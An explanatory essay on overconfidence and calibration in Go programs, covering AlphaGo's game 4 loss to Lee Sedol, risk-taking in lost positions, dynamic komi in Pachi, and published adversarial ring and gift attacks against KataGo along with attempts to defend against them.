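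But the prior of move 78 does not explain why the estimate stayed high afterwards. Once the stone was on the board, every simulation started from a position that included it, however low a probability the policy network had assigned it. AlphaGo then had several more turns to detect the problem. The contributor who cited the chart argued that a longer search at move 79 would probably not have helped, since the estimate did not fall until move 87.

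In the later search, White's best follow-up moves may also have had low priors, so that few simulations reached the positions that would have revealed the danger. The value network and the rollouts may also have misjudged the positions they did evaluate. The value network was trained on self-play games. If the self-play network seldom played White's best continuation in those games, Black would usually have won them, and an estimate of 70% would have been about right for those games but far too high against Lee. The rollouts would have been prone to the same error, because they used an even weaker policy. Averaging the two evaluations reduces only the errors they don't share. This explanation fits AlphaGo's design but is a conjecture about this game.

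### "Delusions" in one game out of five

A single loss after a 70% win estimate is almost no evidence about calibration. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, gave better evidence in *David Silver*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He recalled that before the match the team had found that AlphaGo developed what they called a *delusion* in about one game out of five. He described a delusion as a hole in the program's knowledge that kept it from fully understanding a position for tens of moves. Silver said that AlphaGo seemed to play far above any human except when it had a delusion, when the opposite was true.

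Before the first game, each team member held up fingers to predict how many games AlphaGo would win. Silver held up four because he expected one delusion in five games. His account is more useful than an explanation invented after the defeat because he expected a failure beforehand, although the public learned of this only four years later.

The final score of 4–1 adds little support for the figure of one in five. Suppose that AlphaGo loses every game in which it has a delusion and wins all the others, and that the games are independent. At a rate of 20%, the chance of exactly one loss in five games is

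5 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41

AlphaGo's chance of losing exactly one game in five would be 33% if its true loss rate were 10% per game, and 26% if it were 40%. Silver made the best prediction available given his figure of 20%, but five games cannot distinguish that figure from one half or twice as large.

AlphaGo could also have delusions without being overconfident on average. Suppose it estimates its chance of winning at 70% in the middle of each of five games, then has a delusion in one and loses it, but wins the other four. Its mean estimate is 70% and its success rate is 80%, so by the overconfidence gap it is underconfident by 10 points, even though it was badly wrong in one game. To show that delusions made AlphaGo overconfident overall, DeepMind would have to show that its estimates in the other games were not low enough to compensate. Silver describes something closer to a failure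 of discrimination, in which the estimates don't separate games with a hidden problem from games without one.

Game 4 only partly fits Silver's description of errors that last for tens of moves. AlphaGo's estimate was visibly wrong for eight moves, from 79 to 87, and then collapsed. Silver may have been counting the bad play that followed, or a misjudgment that began before move 78. He said on the podcast both that AlphaGo's evaluation tumbled after Lee's sequence and that the program was then unable to understand the position. A program may still play badly after its estimate has correctly fallen, but it is no longer overconfident.

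The number of games behind the one-in-five figure, the opponents and the method of counting are all unknown. The opponents matter a great deal. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues reported, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. If it had a delusion in a fifth of those games, it still won at least 98 of the 99 games with delusions. Either delusions were much rarer in that tournament or the other programs were too weak to exploit them.

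Win rates against weak opponents can therefore hide the fault completely, and DeepMind had few ways to look for it without a player like Lee. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that the programmers did not consider themselves good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses. After the fourth game, the news site beSUCCESS carried a similar statement that weaknesses are hard to find through internal evaluations alone.

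### Game 5, when AlphaGo was right

Two days later, in game 5, AlphaGo played White, and the American commentator Michael Redmond compared its move 48 with its mistake in game 4. At move 58, in the same fight, it played an exchange that let Lee capture a group it could apparently have saved. Silver recalled that DeepMind's team was convinced they were watching another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo really was winning.

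*Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), DeepMind's commentary on game 5, reports that AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 56% at move 26. After AlphaGo gave up a group of stones, Fan Hui checked the data and found that the estimate had barely changed. It was above 70% at move 68, 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

Fan considered AlphaGo's choice at move 58 foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but he found that the lost stones still had some use. They made a large gain possible with move 60, which would have failed earlier. This could be why the estimate held steady when the group died.

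Neither AlphaGo's victory nor its defeat in game 4 proves whether its estimates were accurate. Lee made a mistake at move 79, when he secured a group instead of extending into the centre. According to Fan and colleagues, AlphaGo preferred the extension for Black, and the outcome would then have remained uncertain. A calibrated estimate at move 68 would have had to allow for the chance that Lee would extend. AlphaGo may also have won despite real errors in the early fight, and Hassabis said its early play contained a bad mistake.

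Game 5 is better evidence of how well observers could judge AlphaGo's estimates than of AlphaGo's calibration. Near move 80, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% in game 4 and 76% in game 5, and in both games strong players saw it make moves that looked like blunders. AlphaGo's developers could not tell from this which estimate to believe. Silver concluded that designers should trust a system whose judgment exceeds their own, but that advice would have misled anyone who followed it during moves 79 to 86 of game 4.

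The team's mistake also casts some doubt on the one-in-five figure. Silver did not say how the team counted delusions. The figure may be too high if DeepMind counted every case where its experts thought AlphaGo had misjudged a position, since that would include game 5, or too low if it counted only games in which the estimate suddenly collapsed, since that would miss every delusion the opponent failed to exploit. A count based on independent replays of the disputed positions would avoid both problems.

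### Whether later versions had the same fault

Silver traced the delusions to the human games used in training, to the search and to the learning algorithm itself. His remedy was more self-play, because a program that rates a position as winning and then loses can learn from the error. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned entirely from self-play, beat an earlier AlphaGo 100 games to 0. A version developed between those two won all 60 of its games against strong human players.

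These results limit how often AlphaGo Zero can have lost games to delusions. If it had lost a fifth of its games to them, the chance of 100 straight wins would have been 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 5 billion. Even with a loss rate of 3%, the chance would have been only about 5%. But the limit covers only delusions that the earlier AlphaGo could exploit. An opponent that shared some of AlphaGo Zero's gaps in knowledge, or was too far behind by the middle of the game, would fail to exploit many delusions, as the other Go programs may have done in the 495-game tournament.

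DeepMind does not appear to have published the games behind the original figure, or a delusion rate for AlphaGo Zero or any later program. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that DeepMind released commentary, with AlphaGo's assessments, on the five games against Lee and three games AlphaGo played against itself. Eight games are too few to measure calibration or the frequency of an error that occurs in one game out of five.

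Silver made the testable prediction that AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, would beat its earlier version 100–0 if trained with much more computing power. That result would show that the program had become stronger, but not that it had stopped misjudging rare positions. Silver accepted that correcting one error can create another, but argued that self-play still makes progress towards perfect play if the program can represent every position separately. No program can do this for the roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions in Go. A neural network has to generalise from the positions it has seen, and self-play corrects a false estimate only if one of the two copies playing each other finds the moves that expose it. KataGo, which also learned without human games, still loses from certain rare positions while estimating that it is almost sure to win.

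## Why Go programs gamble when they are behind

AlphaGo began a run of bad moves around move 87 of game 4, just as its estimated chance of winning collapsed, so high confidence cannot explain them. AlphaGo's goal and search method can explain the moves instead. Its goal was to win by any margin, which makes large risks sensible in a losing position. Its search also averaged over replies that a strong opponent would never choose, which can make a hopeless risk look worth taking.

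### Chance of winning or margin of victory

Early Go programs usually tried to maximise their expected territory. *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees* (Chen, 2004) argued that this would suit players who bet a dollar on every point, but that a tournament rewards only the win. In one tournament game, Chen's program, Go Intellect, was about 20 points ahead and could have practically guaranteed victory by making its last large group safe. Instead, it chose a move that seemed to gain more territory, and it lost after the opponent killed the group.

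Suppose a program that is ahead is choosing between two moves. One wins by half a point 98% of the time and narrowly loses otherwise. The other wins by 20 points 90% of the time and loses by 10 points otherwise. The second has a much higher expected score, but a program that maximises its chance of winning plays the first.

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Hassabis attributed the narrow margin to this objective, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). The final score therefore didn't show how close the game had been. Andy Okun, reporting from the same event, wrote that professionals saw a drawback in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. A version of AlphaGo given three such stones might play so slowly that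 its opponent could catch up.

But slack moves are not always safe. Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, described how they arise in Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many games. When a program is far ahead, it wins almost every simulation whatever it plays. A move that strengthens its position then scores only slightly better than one that does nothing, so random variation can determine which one it picks. Baudiš found that programs in this situation also entered dangerous sequences carelessly and could lose a won game.

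### When the gamble is right

When quiet play is certain to lose, a program rewarded only for winning should gamble, as in the earlier example of a move that wins 3% of the time. The gamble is often an *overplay*, a move that is too ambitious for the position and backfires if the opponent replies correctly. An overplay that works 15% of the time is then the best move, however large the loss when it fails.

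Chen built this reasoning into Go Intellect. The program gave more weight to attacks and invasions when its estimated chance of winning was low, and to protecting its own groups and territory when the chance was high. This improved its play. But when the board held unsettled fights, a version that directly maximised its chance of winning did slightly worse than one that counted territory. The program could not estimate the results of those fights well enough to benefit from the better objective.

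The 15% in the example has to come from the opponent's mistakes. Against a perfect opponent, every move in a lost position has no chance of winning, so the program would have no reason to choose one over another. To gamble sensibly, the program therefore has to predict how often this particular opponent will make mistakes.

### When the gamble is an error of the search

Now suppose a losing program can play a quiet move that wins 12% of the time, or make a threat. The threat has one refutation. If the opponent finds it, the program wins 10% of the time, and if the opponent plays anything else, the program wins 90% of the time. Against correct play, the threat is worth 10%, so the quiet move is better. But if the search gives 5% of its weight to replies that miss the refutation, it values the threat at

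0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

and the program plays it.

This calculation has the same form as the one for the good gamble. The threat would be correct against an opponent who missed the refutation more than 2.5% of the time, since 10% + 0.025 × 80% = 12%. A beginner might miss it that often, but a professional facing an obvious threat would not. The 5% reflects how the search divides its effort, not how often the opponent will make a mistake, because the search has to try some bad replies to determine that they are bad.

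The weight on bad replies falls as the search continues. In AlphaGo's search formula, suppose again that the constant *c* is 5, and that the bad replies together have half of the prior. On the scale from −1 to +1, they are 1.6 worse for the opponent than the refutation, so the search keeps visiting them only while their bonus makes up that difference. Their share of *N* visits is then roughly

5 × 0.5 / (1.6 × √*N*)

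This is about 5% after 1,000 visits, 2.5% after 4,000 and 0.5% after 100,000. A long search would therefore eventually prefer the quiet move. The error lasts longer deep in the tree, where each position gets few visits.

This error also does more harm when the program is behind. Its size is the weight on bad replies multiplied by what the program gains if the opponent chooses one. In the example, this is 0.05 × 80 = 4 percentage points. If the program were winning and the threat were worth 85% against the correct reply, a bad reply could add at most 15 points, so the error would be at most 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points.

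Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, used this kind of averaging to explain AlphaGo's play in game 4. He singled out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later options. In his view, AlphaGo's search found Lee's correct reply to each threat but also counted the possibility that Lee would play elsewhere. The value network could have rated AlphaGo's position as worse after the exchange, but it had no way to override the average.

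Kierulf proposed treating the reply to a direct threat as a yes-or-no question and searching it with *minimax*, which assumes that the opponent plays the best reply and ignores the others. In the example, minimax values the threat at 10%, and the program plays the quiet move. Kierulf's explanation is an outside expert's reading of the moves and cites no records of AlphaGo's search. The visit counts above also call for caution, because a long search should have given nearly all the weight to a single obvious refutation. AlphaGo may also have misjudged the positions that followed, or its rollouts may have missed the refutation.

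If Kierulf is right, the threats are poor evidence of overconfidence. In the example, the program rates the threat 4 percentage points too high because it gives unlikely replies too much weight, but it still puts its chance of winning at only 14%. AlphaGo's overconfidence in game 4 came at moves 79 to 86, before the wild moves that a spectator might take as a sign of it.

### Shifting the score to make the game look even

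Baudiš, the main developer of the Go program Pachi, studied another reason programs play poorly in lopsided positions. When a program loses nearly all its simulations, the differences between its moves become small compared with the random variation in the results, which Baudiš called a low signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose the final scores of simulated games follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points. In an even position, a move that gains one point raises the win rate by about 2.7 percentage points. When the program is 30 points behind, it wins only 2.3% of simulations, and the same gain adds only 0.4 percentage points. Random variation shrinks too, but by less, so the search needs more than four times as many simulations to detect the better move. Systematic errors also do more harm. An error of 4 percentage points in a move's win rate outweighs about 1.5 points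 of territory in the even position, but about 7 points when the program is 30 behind. The program then tends to choose whichever move its simulations overrate the most, and Baudiš found that this move often had a trivial refutation.

*Dynamic komi* is a remedy for this. Komi is the name for the extra points that White receives for moving second. The program changes this number inside its search until the game looks roughly even, while the real score stays the same. A program that is 30 points behind might search as if it had 30 extra points. It then looks for moves that keep the deficit from growing, and it can catch up if the opponent makes mistakes. Baudiš tested three versions:

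- The linear version applies only to handicap games. When Pachi has received handicap stones, it gives its opponent 7 imaginary points for each one and reduces the total steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, this means 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100.
- The score-based version shifts komi by the average result of recent simulations, and makes much smaller changes late in the game.
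- The value-based version uses the program's estimated chance of winning. If this falls below 45%, Pachi gives itself a point, and if it rises above 50%, Pachi gives the opponent one. Pachi never gives itself more than 30 points, and it gives up all such help when the game is about 95% complete, so that it can resign a hopeless position.

In games without a handicap, the value-based version beat ordinary Pachi, and its advantage grew with thinking time. The score-based version was weaker than ordinary Pachi.

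| Version of Pachi | Opponent | Minutes per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Ordinary Pachi | 3.6 | 46% ± 2% |
| Value-based | Ordinary Pachi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4% |
| Value-based | Ordinary Pachi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2% |
| Value-based | Ordinary Pachi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2% |
| Value-based | Ordinary Pachi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4% |
| Ordinary | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2% |
| Value-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29% ± 2.6% |

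The gain against GNU Go, an older program built mainly on hand-written Go knowledge, was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvements were clearer in handicap games. The linear version helped when Pachi received the extra stones but not when it gave them, while the value-based version helped in both cases.

These results suggest that some of Pachi's play in lopsided positions was mistaken. If its gambles had all been correct, a search that aimed at the wrong score should not have won more games. But shifting the target score also discourages slack play when the program is ahead, and the results don't show how much of the gain came from each effect.

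Other programmers had doubted the method because it deliberately puts false results into the search tree. Baudiš changed komi during a single search, so the tree combined results for different scores, and found that this did little harm. In a journal article on this work, Baudiš (2011) proposed more generally that search trees can tolerate such changes. Dynamic komi did not solve the problem, and Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, still listed poor endgame play in nearly won positions among the weaknesses of the best programs.

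Dynamic komi also makes confidence harder to measure. Pachi's estimated chance of winning stays near 50% because the program keeps changing the score to hold it there. Comparing that estimate with Pachi's real results would show large errors unrelated to how accurately it evaluates positions.

Kierulf used the technique in SmartGo but doubted that it would work for AlphaGo. As he understood it, AlphaGo's value network estimated which side was winning but not by how many points, so the program could not easily evaluate a position as if the score were different.

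### How wrong the estimates were in lost positions

The same weakness in simulations can cause overconfidence before a program's estimates show that it is losing. Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013, before AlphaGo, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. One test used 15 positions on a 9-by-9 board with Black to play. In each position, White had two groups that a competent player could keep alive, and Black would lose if both survived. The correct estimate of Black's chance of winning was therefore always zero.

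Seven of the programs could report their estimates. Huang and Müller counted a position as solved if the program put Black's chance of winning at or below a threshold of 30%, 40% or 50%, and they increased the number of simulations from 1,000 to 128,000. Fuego solved none of the 15 positions at the 30% threshold, even with 128,000 simulations. At 50%, most programs still failed in more than half of the positions, which means they gave Black a better than even chance in games that were lost. The programs solved more positions at 40% and 50% than at 30%, so many of the estimates above 30% were still no higher than 50%.

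Two simultaneous fights are hard to evaluate because the errors combine. Suppose the simulations get each fight right 60% of the time. White has to survive both, so it wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the simulations, and the program gives Black a 64% chance of winning a lost position. The simulations would have to get each fight right about 95% of the time for that estimate to fall to 10%. When Huang and Müller made one of White's groups completely safe, most programs did much better, because the search could often resolve the remaining fight.

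Extra simulations generally helped only slightly in another 33 positions, where the programs had to find the right move around a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. One program, Aya, did improve from 27 correct answers to 32. Fuego, whose simulations contained no special knowledge of seki, failed in about half of the cases. Zen, whose developers described its simulations as slow but well informed, solved all 33 at its best. It also solved most of the positions with two safe groups.

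Baudiš described how a search can repeatedly misjudge a local fight. When the search tree contains the correct answer to the fight, the losing side's moves there look bad, so the search turns to an unrelated move. The simulations after that move then misplay the fight again. This is a form of the *horizon effect*, in which a program pushes a bad outcome beyond the part of the game it examines carefully. Baudiš thought it contributed to most losses by programs of this type.

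In a 2010 game against Fuego, the professional Ping-Chiang Chou thought he had won by move 12, but Fuego's estimate of its own winning chances stayed close to 50% for the next thirty moves. Huang and Müller attributed many of Fuego's problems as Black to excessive optimism about killing one of two White groups. This optimism fits the definition of overconfidence much better than AlphaGo's futile threats do.

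The test shows that the programs could not distinguish its 15 lost positions from uncertain ones. It cannot show that they were overconfident in general, because Huang and Müller chose only positions that Black had lost. The same estimates would have been too pessimistic for White.

### Adding score to the objective

A program can also maximise a mixture of winning and score, so that points still count when the result seems settled. In Pachi's simulations, for example, 96% of the value came from the result and 4% from the score difference. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues trained a program on the 9-by-9 board to aim for high scores. They reported that it could avoid slack moves and recover from severe disadvantages against weak opponents.

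KataGo uses a larger score term, which Wu added to improve its play in handicap games and its usefulness for analysing human games. If *x* is the final margin in points, the value of a result is

*U* = *u*<sub>win</sub> + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)/*b*)

Here *u*<sub>win</sub> is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the margin KataGo predicts at the start of the search, and *b* is the width of the board. Wu set the constant *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and to 0.4 afterwards.

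The arctangent makes points near the predicted margin worth the most. With *c* at 0.4 on a full board, beating the prediction by 10 points is worth as much as raising the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, but the next 10 points are worth only about 4 percentage points. Wu chose this shape so that KataGo would take simple, likely gains without chasing huge, improbable ones.

The score term changes which gambles are worth taking. Suppose KataGo predicts a loss by 5 points, and quiet play would produce exactly that. An overplay wins by 1 point if it works and loses by 60 if it fails. A program that cared only about winning would play it for any chance above zero, but KataGo would require about 13%. It would still play the overplay that works 15% of the time but would refuse one that works 3% of the time. (This treats the margins as known, while KataGo estimates an average and a spread.)

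Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector (2020), wrote in *KataGo new run* that the program only partly maximises its score and might still lean towards safe or aggressive moves depending on who was ahead. The experiments in the original paper don't isolate how much the score term changes KataGo's strength. The term also doesn't correct KataGo's estimated chance of winning, which comes from a separate output of the network. If that output gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning a lost position, KataGo will play as though it were protecting a lead.

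## KataGo's confident losses in positions it rarely sees

An opponent can steer KataGo into lost positions that it rates as near-certain wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to do this. Amateurs can beat this program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game.

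### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues call the attacking program the *adversary*. It was trained much like KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Whenever its tree search reached a position with KataGo to move, it took the move from KataGo's policy network. The adversary therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

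The adversary would have learned slowly if it lost every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a harder opponent each time its win rate passed a threshold. Its last opponents used the strongest KataGo network of the time with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits (simulations) per move.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which they estimated at 15,881 GPU-days or more. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives 10%, because it uses a higher estimate for KataGo of 21,681 GPU-days. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

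The attack changed between versions of the paper. The first version, from 2022, described a program that beats KataGo only when KataGo searches little or not at all. The program secures one corner and leaves a few stones elsewhere. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, KataGo gets no points for territory where enemy stones remain, but it passes without capturing them. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with KataGo behind. KataGo won 1.2% of 250 such games, but after its last move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its overconfidence gap across all 250 games, including the wins, was at least 98 percentage points. The adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on such games, estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6% and won 98.8%. Neural networks can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if they have trained on them.

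Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a new adversary against the protected KataGo, and it found a way to capture large ring-shaped groups of stones. This ring attack first appeared in the second version of the paper, and the third version used a stronger adversary. The fourth, which is close to the text published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, gives these win rates for the ring attack against KataGo without the passing rule:

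| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With the passing rule in place, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays above human level from about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%.

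The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Another member of the team, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The attack therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

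### One game, from a 90% estimate to a lost group

The expert analysed one game in detail, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at more than 90% before move 10. A strong human would also have had a large advantage in this position.

At move 20, the adversary began to build a square of four stones that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edge and left the centre to Black. From move 74, it used the dead stones to set up an encirclement. KataGo's stones formed a ring around them, and the adversary surrounded the ring from outside over more than 100 moves.

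Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to the analysis, the saving moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's normal strength, and possibly findable by someone who had played for only a few months. Tseng and colleagues note that a human facing this kind of attack can simply capture the stones inside the ring first. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 made the loss of the ring unavoidable. KataGo had no chance of recovering in the 109 moves that followed.

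In games that the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until it collapses, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these estimates with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual result. A forecast of 99% scores 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. For most of a lost game, KataGo's score was far worse than in games against itself, and it approached that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

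Before move 189, a high estimate of winning was correct for a perfect player with the black stones, as AlphaGo's estimate may have been before Lee Sedol's wedge. But KataGo's chance of winning against this opponent was about 4%, because it was going to neglect the ring. After move 189, a high estimate was wrong even for a perfect player.

### Neglect instead of aggression

KataGo's overconfidence in these games leads it to leave a group undefended, rather than to attack wildly or gamble. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning whether or not it protects the ring, protecting the ring appears to gain nothing. The part of KataGo's objective that rewards points will then favour a move that gains territory somewhere else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary leaves the centre to KataGo for a related reason, since KataGo is then strong enough there to ignore several hostile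 moves in a row.

A much weaker, early version of KataGo resisted the later forms of the attack better than the strong one did. According to the expert, the weak version plays many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group. The weak version does not seem to understand the danger any better.

These losses differ from the slack play that Baudiš described, in which a program loses its lead because all its moves seem to win. In the analysed games with the passing rule in place, every KataGo loss came from the capture of a group it had misjudged, not merely from playing too cautiously. A quiet move elsewhere would have been harmless if the ring had been safe.

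The ring attack is also a clear example of a wrong estimate changing what a program does. A correct estimate would have rated saving the ring much higher than playing elsewhere, and KataGo would have saved it without any change to its goals.

### Why a ring-shaped group looks safe

The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. To estimate how safe a large group is, the network has to combine information from stones that are far apart. Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that in a ring-shaped group this information travels around the ring and back to where it started, and that the network cannot detect the repetition. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal play, so self-play would seldom expose the mistake.

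Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation with pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The ring is complete in one position and has a gap in the other, but the score, the safety of every group and the best next move are nearly or exactly the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error.

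They also compared the network's internal activity for these pairs. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels responded very differently to a complete ring and a broken one. Moving a stone in an already broken ring had no such effect. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show where the network responds to a ring, but not that it counts liberties twice. The error may also begin in earlier layers.

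Wu also proposed that the network's design caused these losses. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and a rule learned for small groups might fail on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans, but an adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games with the ring attack, even when the program used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

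The error therefore does not require a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since training only against an equal opponent gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions. Without further training, the original adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that learned by self-play. But the explanation is still an inference from what the programs have in common, and testing it would require a comparably strong program trained by a different method. More self-play of the same kind did not help the transformer, whose weakness appeared early in training and did not appear to shrink as the program improved.

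### How far more search helps

Averaging over many simulations cannot remove an error that they all share. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position where the ring is still on the board, and 1% once the opponent has captured it. If 1% of the simulations get as far as the capture, the average is

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 98%

The estimate falls to 50% only when half the simulations reach the capture. Search can reach that point, because once a few simulations find the capture, later ones will more often choose the opponent moves that lead to it. Whether this happens in time depends on how many moves away the capture is.

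Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at about 1,600 visits. Each was KataGo's last opportunity to win, and the expert chose positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. KataGo preferred a winning move more often with more search: in 2 of the 10 positions at 5,000 visits, 5 at 50,000, 7 at 250,000 and 8 at 500,000.

However, these positions came from an early adversary trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary, trained against far more search, set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid losing, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the early adversary against less search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion visits.

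The fall in the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72% may also exaggerate how much search improves KataGo's judgment. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves from the policy network alone, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. Some of the adversary's losses at high visit counts may therefore be due to its own mistakes. In four of ten games it lost, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo escape.

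### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

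Tseng and colleagues then tried to beat later versions of KataGo and two programs of their own that had defenses. The last column of the table below compares the total computing power used to train the adversary with that used for the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Visits | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
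| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | 512 | Ring with exposed stones | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | Ring with small centre | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

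The figure for the transformer is high because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the existing adversary to it took 409.

In the gift attack, which does not need a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. This revives a dead group of the adversary's. KataGo's network is told which moves the rule forbids, so the error does not come from missing information. Rings are therefore not KataGo's only serious weakness, although the gift attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

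Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, that ring attack's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But after 293 more GPU-days of training, an older adversary found the larger ring and won most of its games. To a human, these rings are all the same problem with the same easy solution. KataGo seems to learn each variant separately, so training corrects its estimates for the rings it has seen, but its estimates for similar rings remain badly wrong.

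Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a KataGo network to resist the latest adversary and an adversary to beat the latest network. The defending network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every earlier adversary but remained vulnerable to new ones. Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as defending against them, which limited how many variants the network could learn from. The training also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original, undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final network when both used 4,096 visits.

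The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. That month, the KataGo project also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. The win rates they measured therefore do not show how vulnerable KataGo was in 2025 or 2026.

### KataGo against exact solutions

*Analysing KataGo*, by Asmaul Husna and Martin Müller of the University of Alberta, compares KataGo's moves with perfect play in endgame puzzles, rather than searching for positions it gets wrong, as an adversary does. Safe stones divide the board into separate areas, so an exact solver can analyse each area and combine the results. In each of the 22 original puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

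A strong KataGo network chose a correct move in 58% of these puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. More search improved results at first, then worsened them. The network did much better on 126 positions from perfectly played endgames, where 98.3% of its moves were correct with 100 visits, but many of these positions have 4 to 10 winning moves. The 90.8% success rate in matches against the solver with 500 visits comes from the same positions. A match is harder than a single move because one mistake can lose it.

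KataGo can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In one puzzle, it gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, although one of them wins by force. After 25,600 visits, it had spent almost all its search on a losing move. In another puzzle, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed too high for it to distinguish them from the winning ones.

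Two examples cannot show which kind of error is more common. Husna and Müller propose measuring the errors separately for winning and losing moves, but leave this to future work. Their puzzles are also artificial, with many small areas of similar value and a margin of half a point, so the success rates do not apply to ordinary games.

### Worst-case and average calibration

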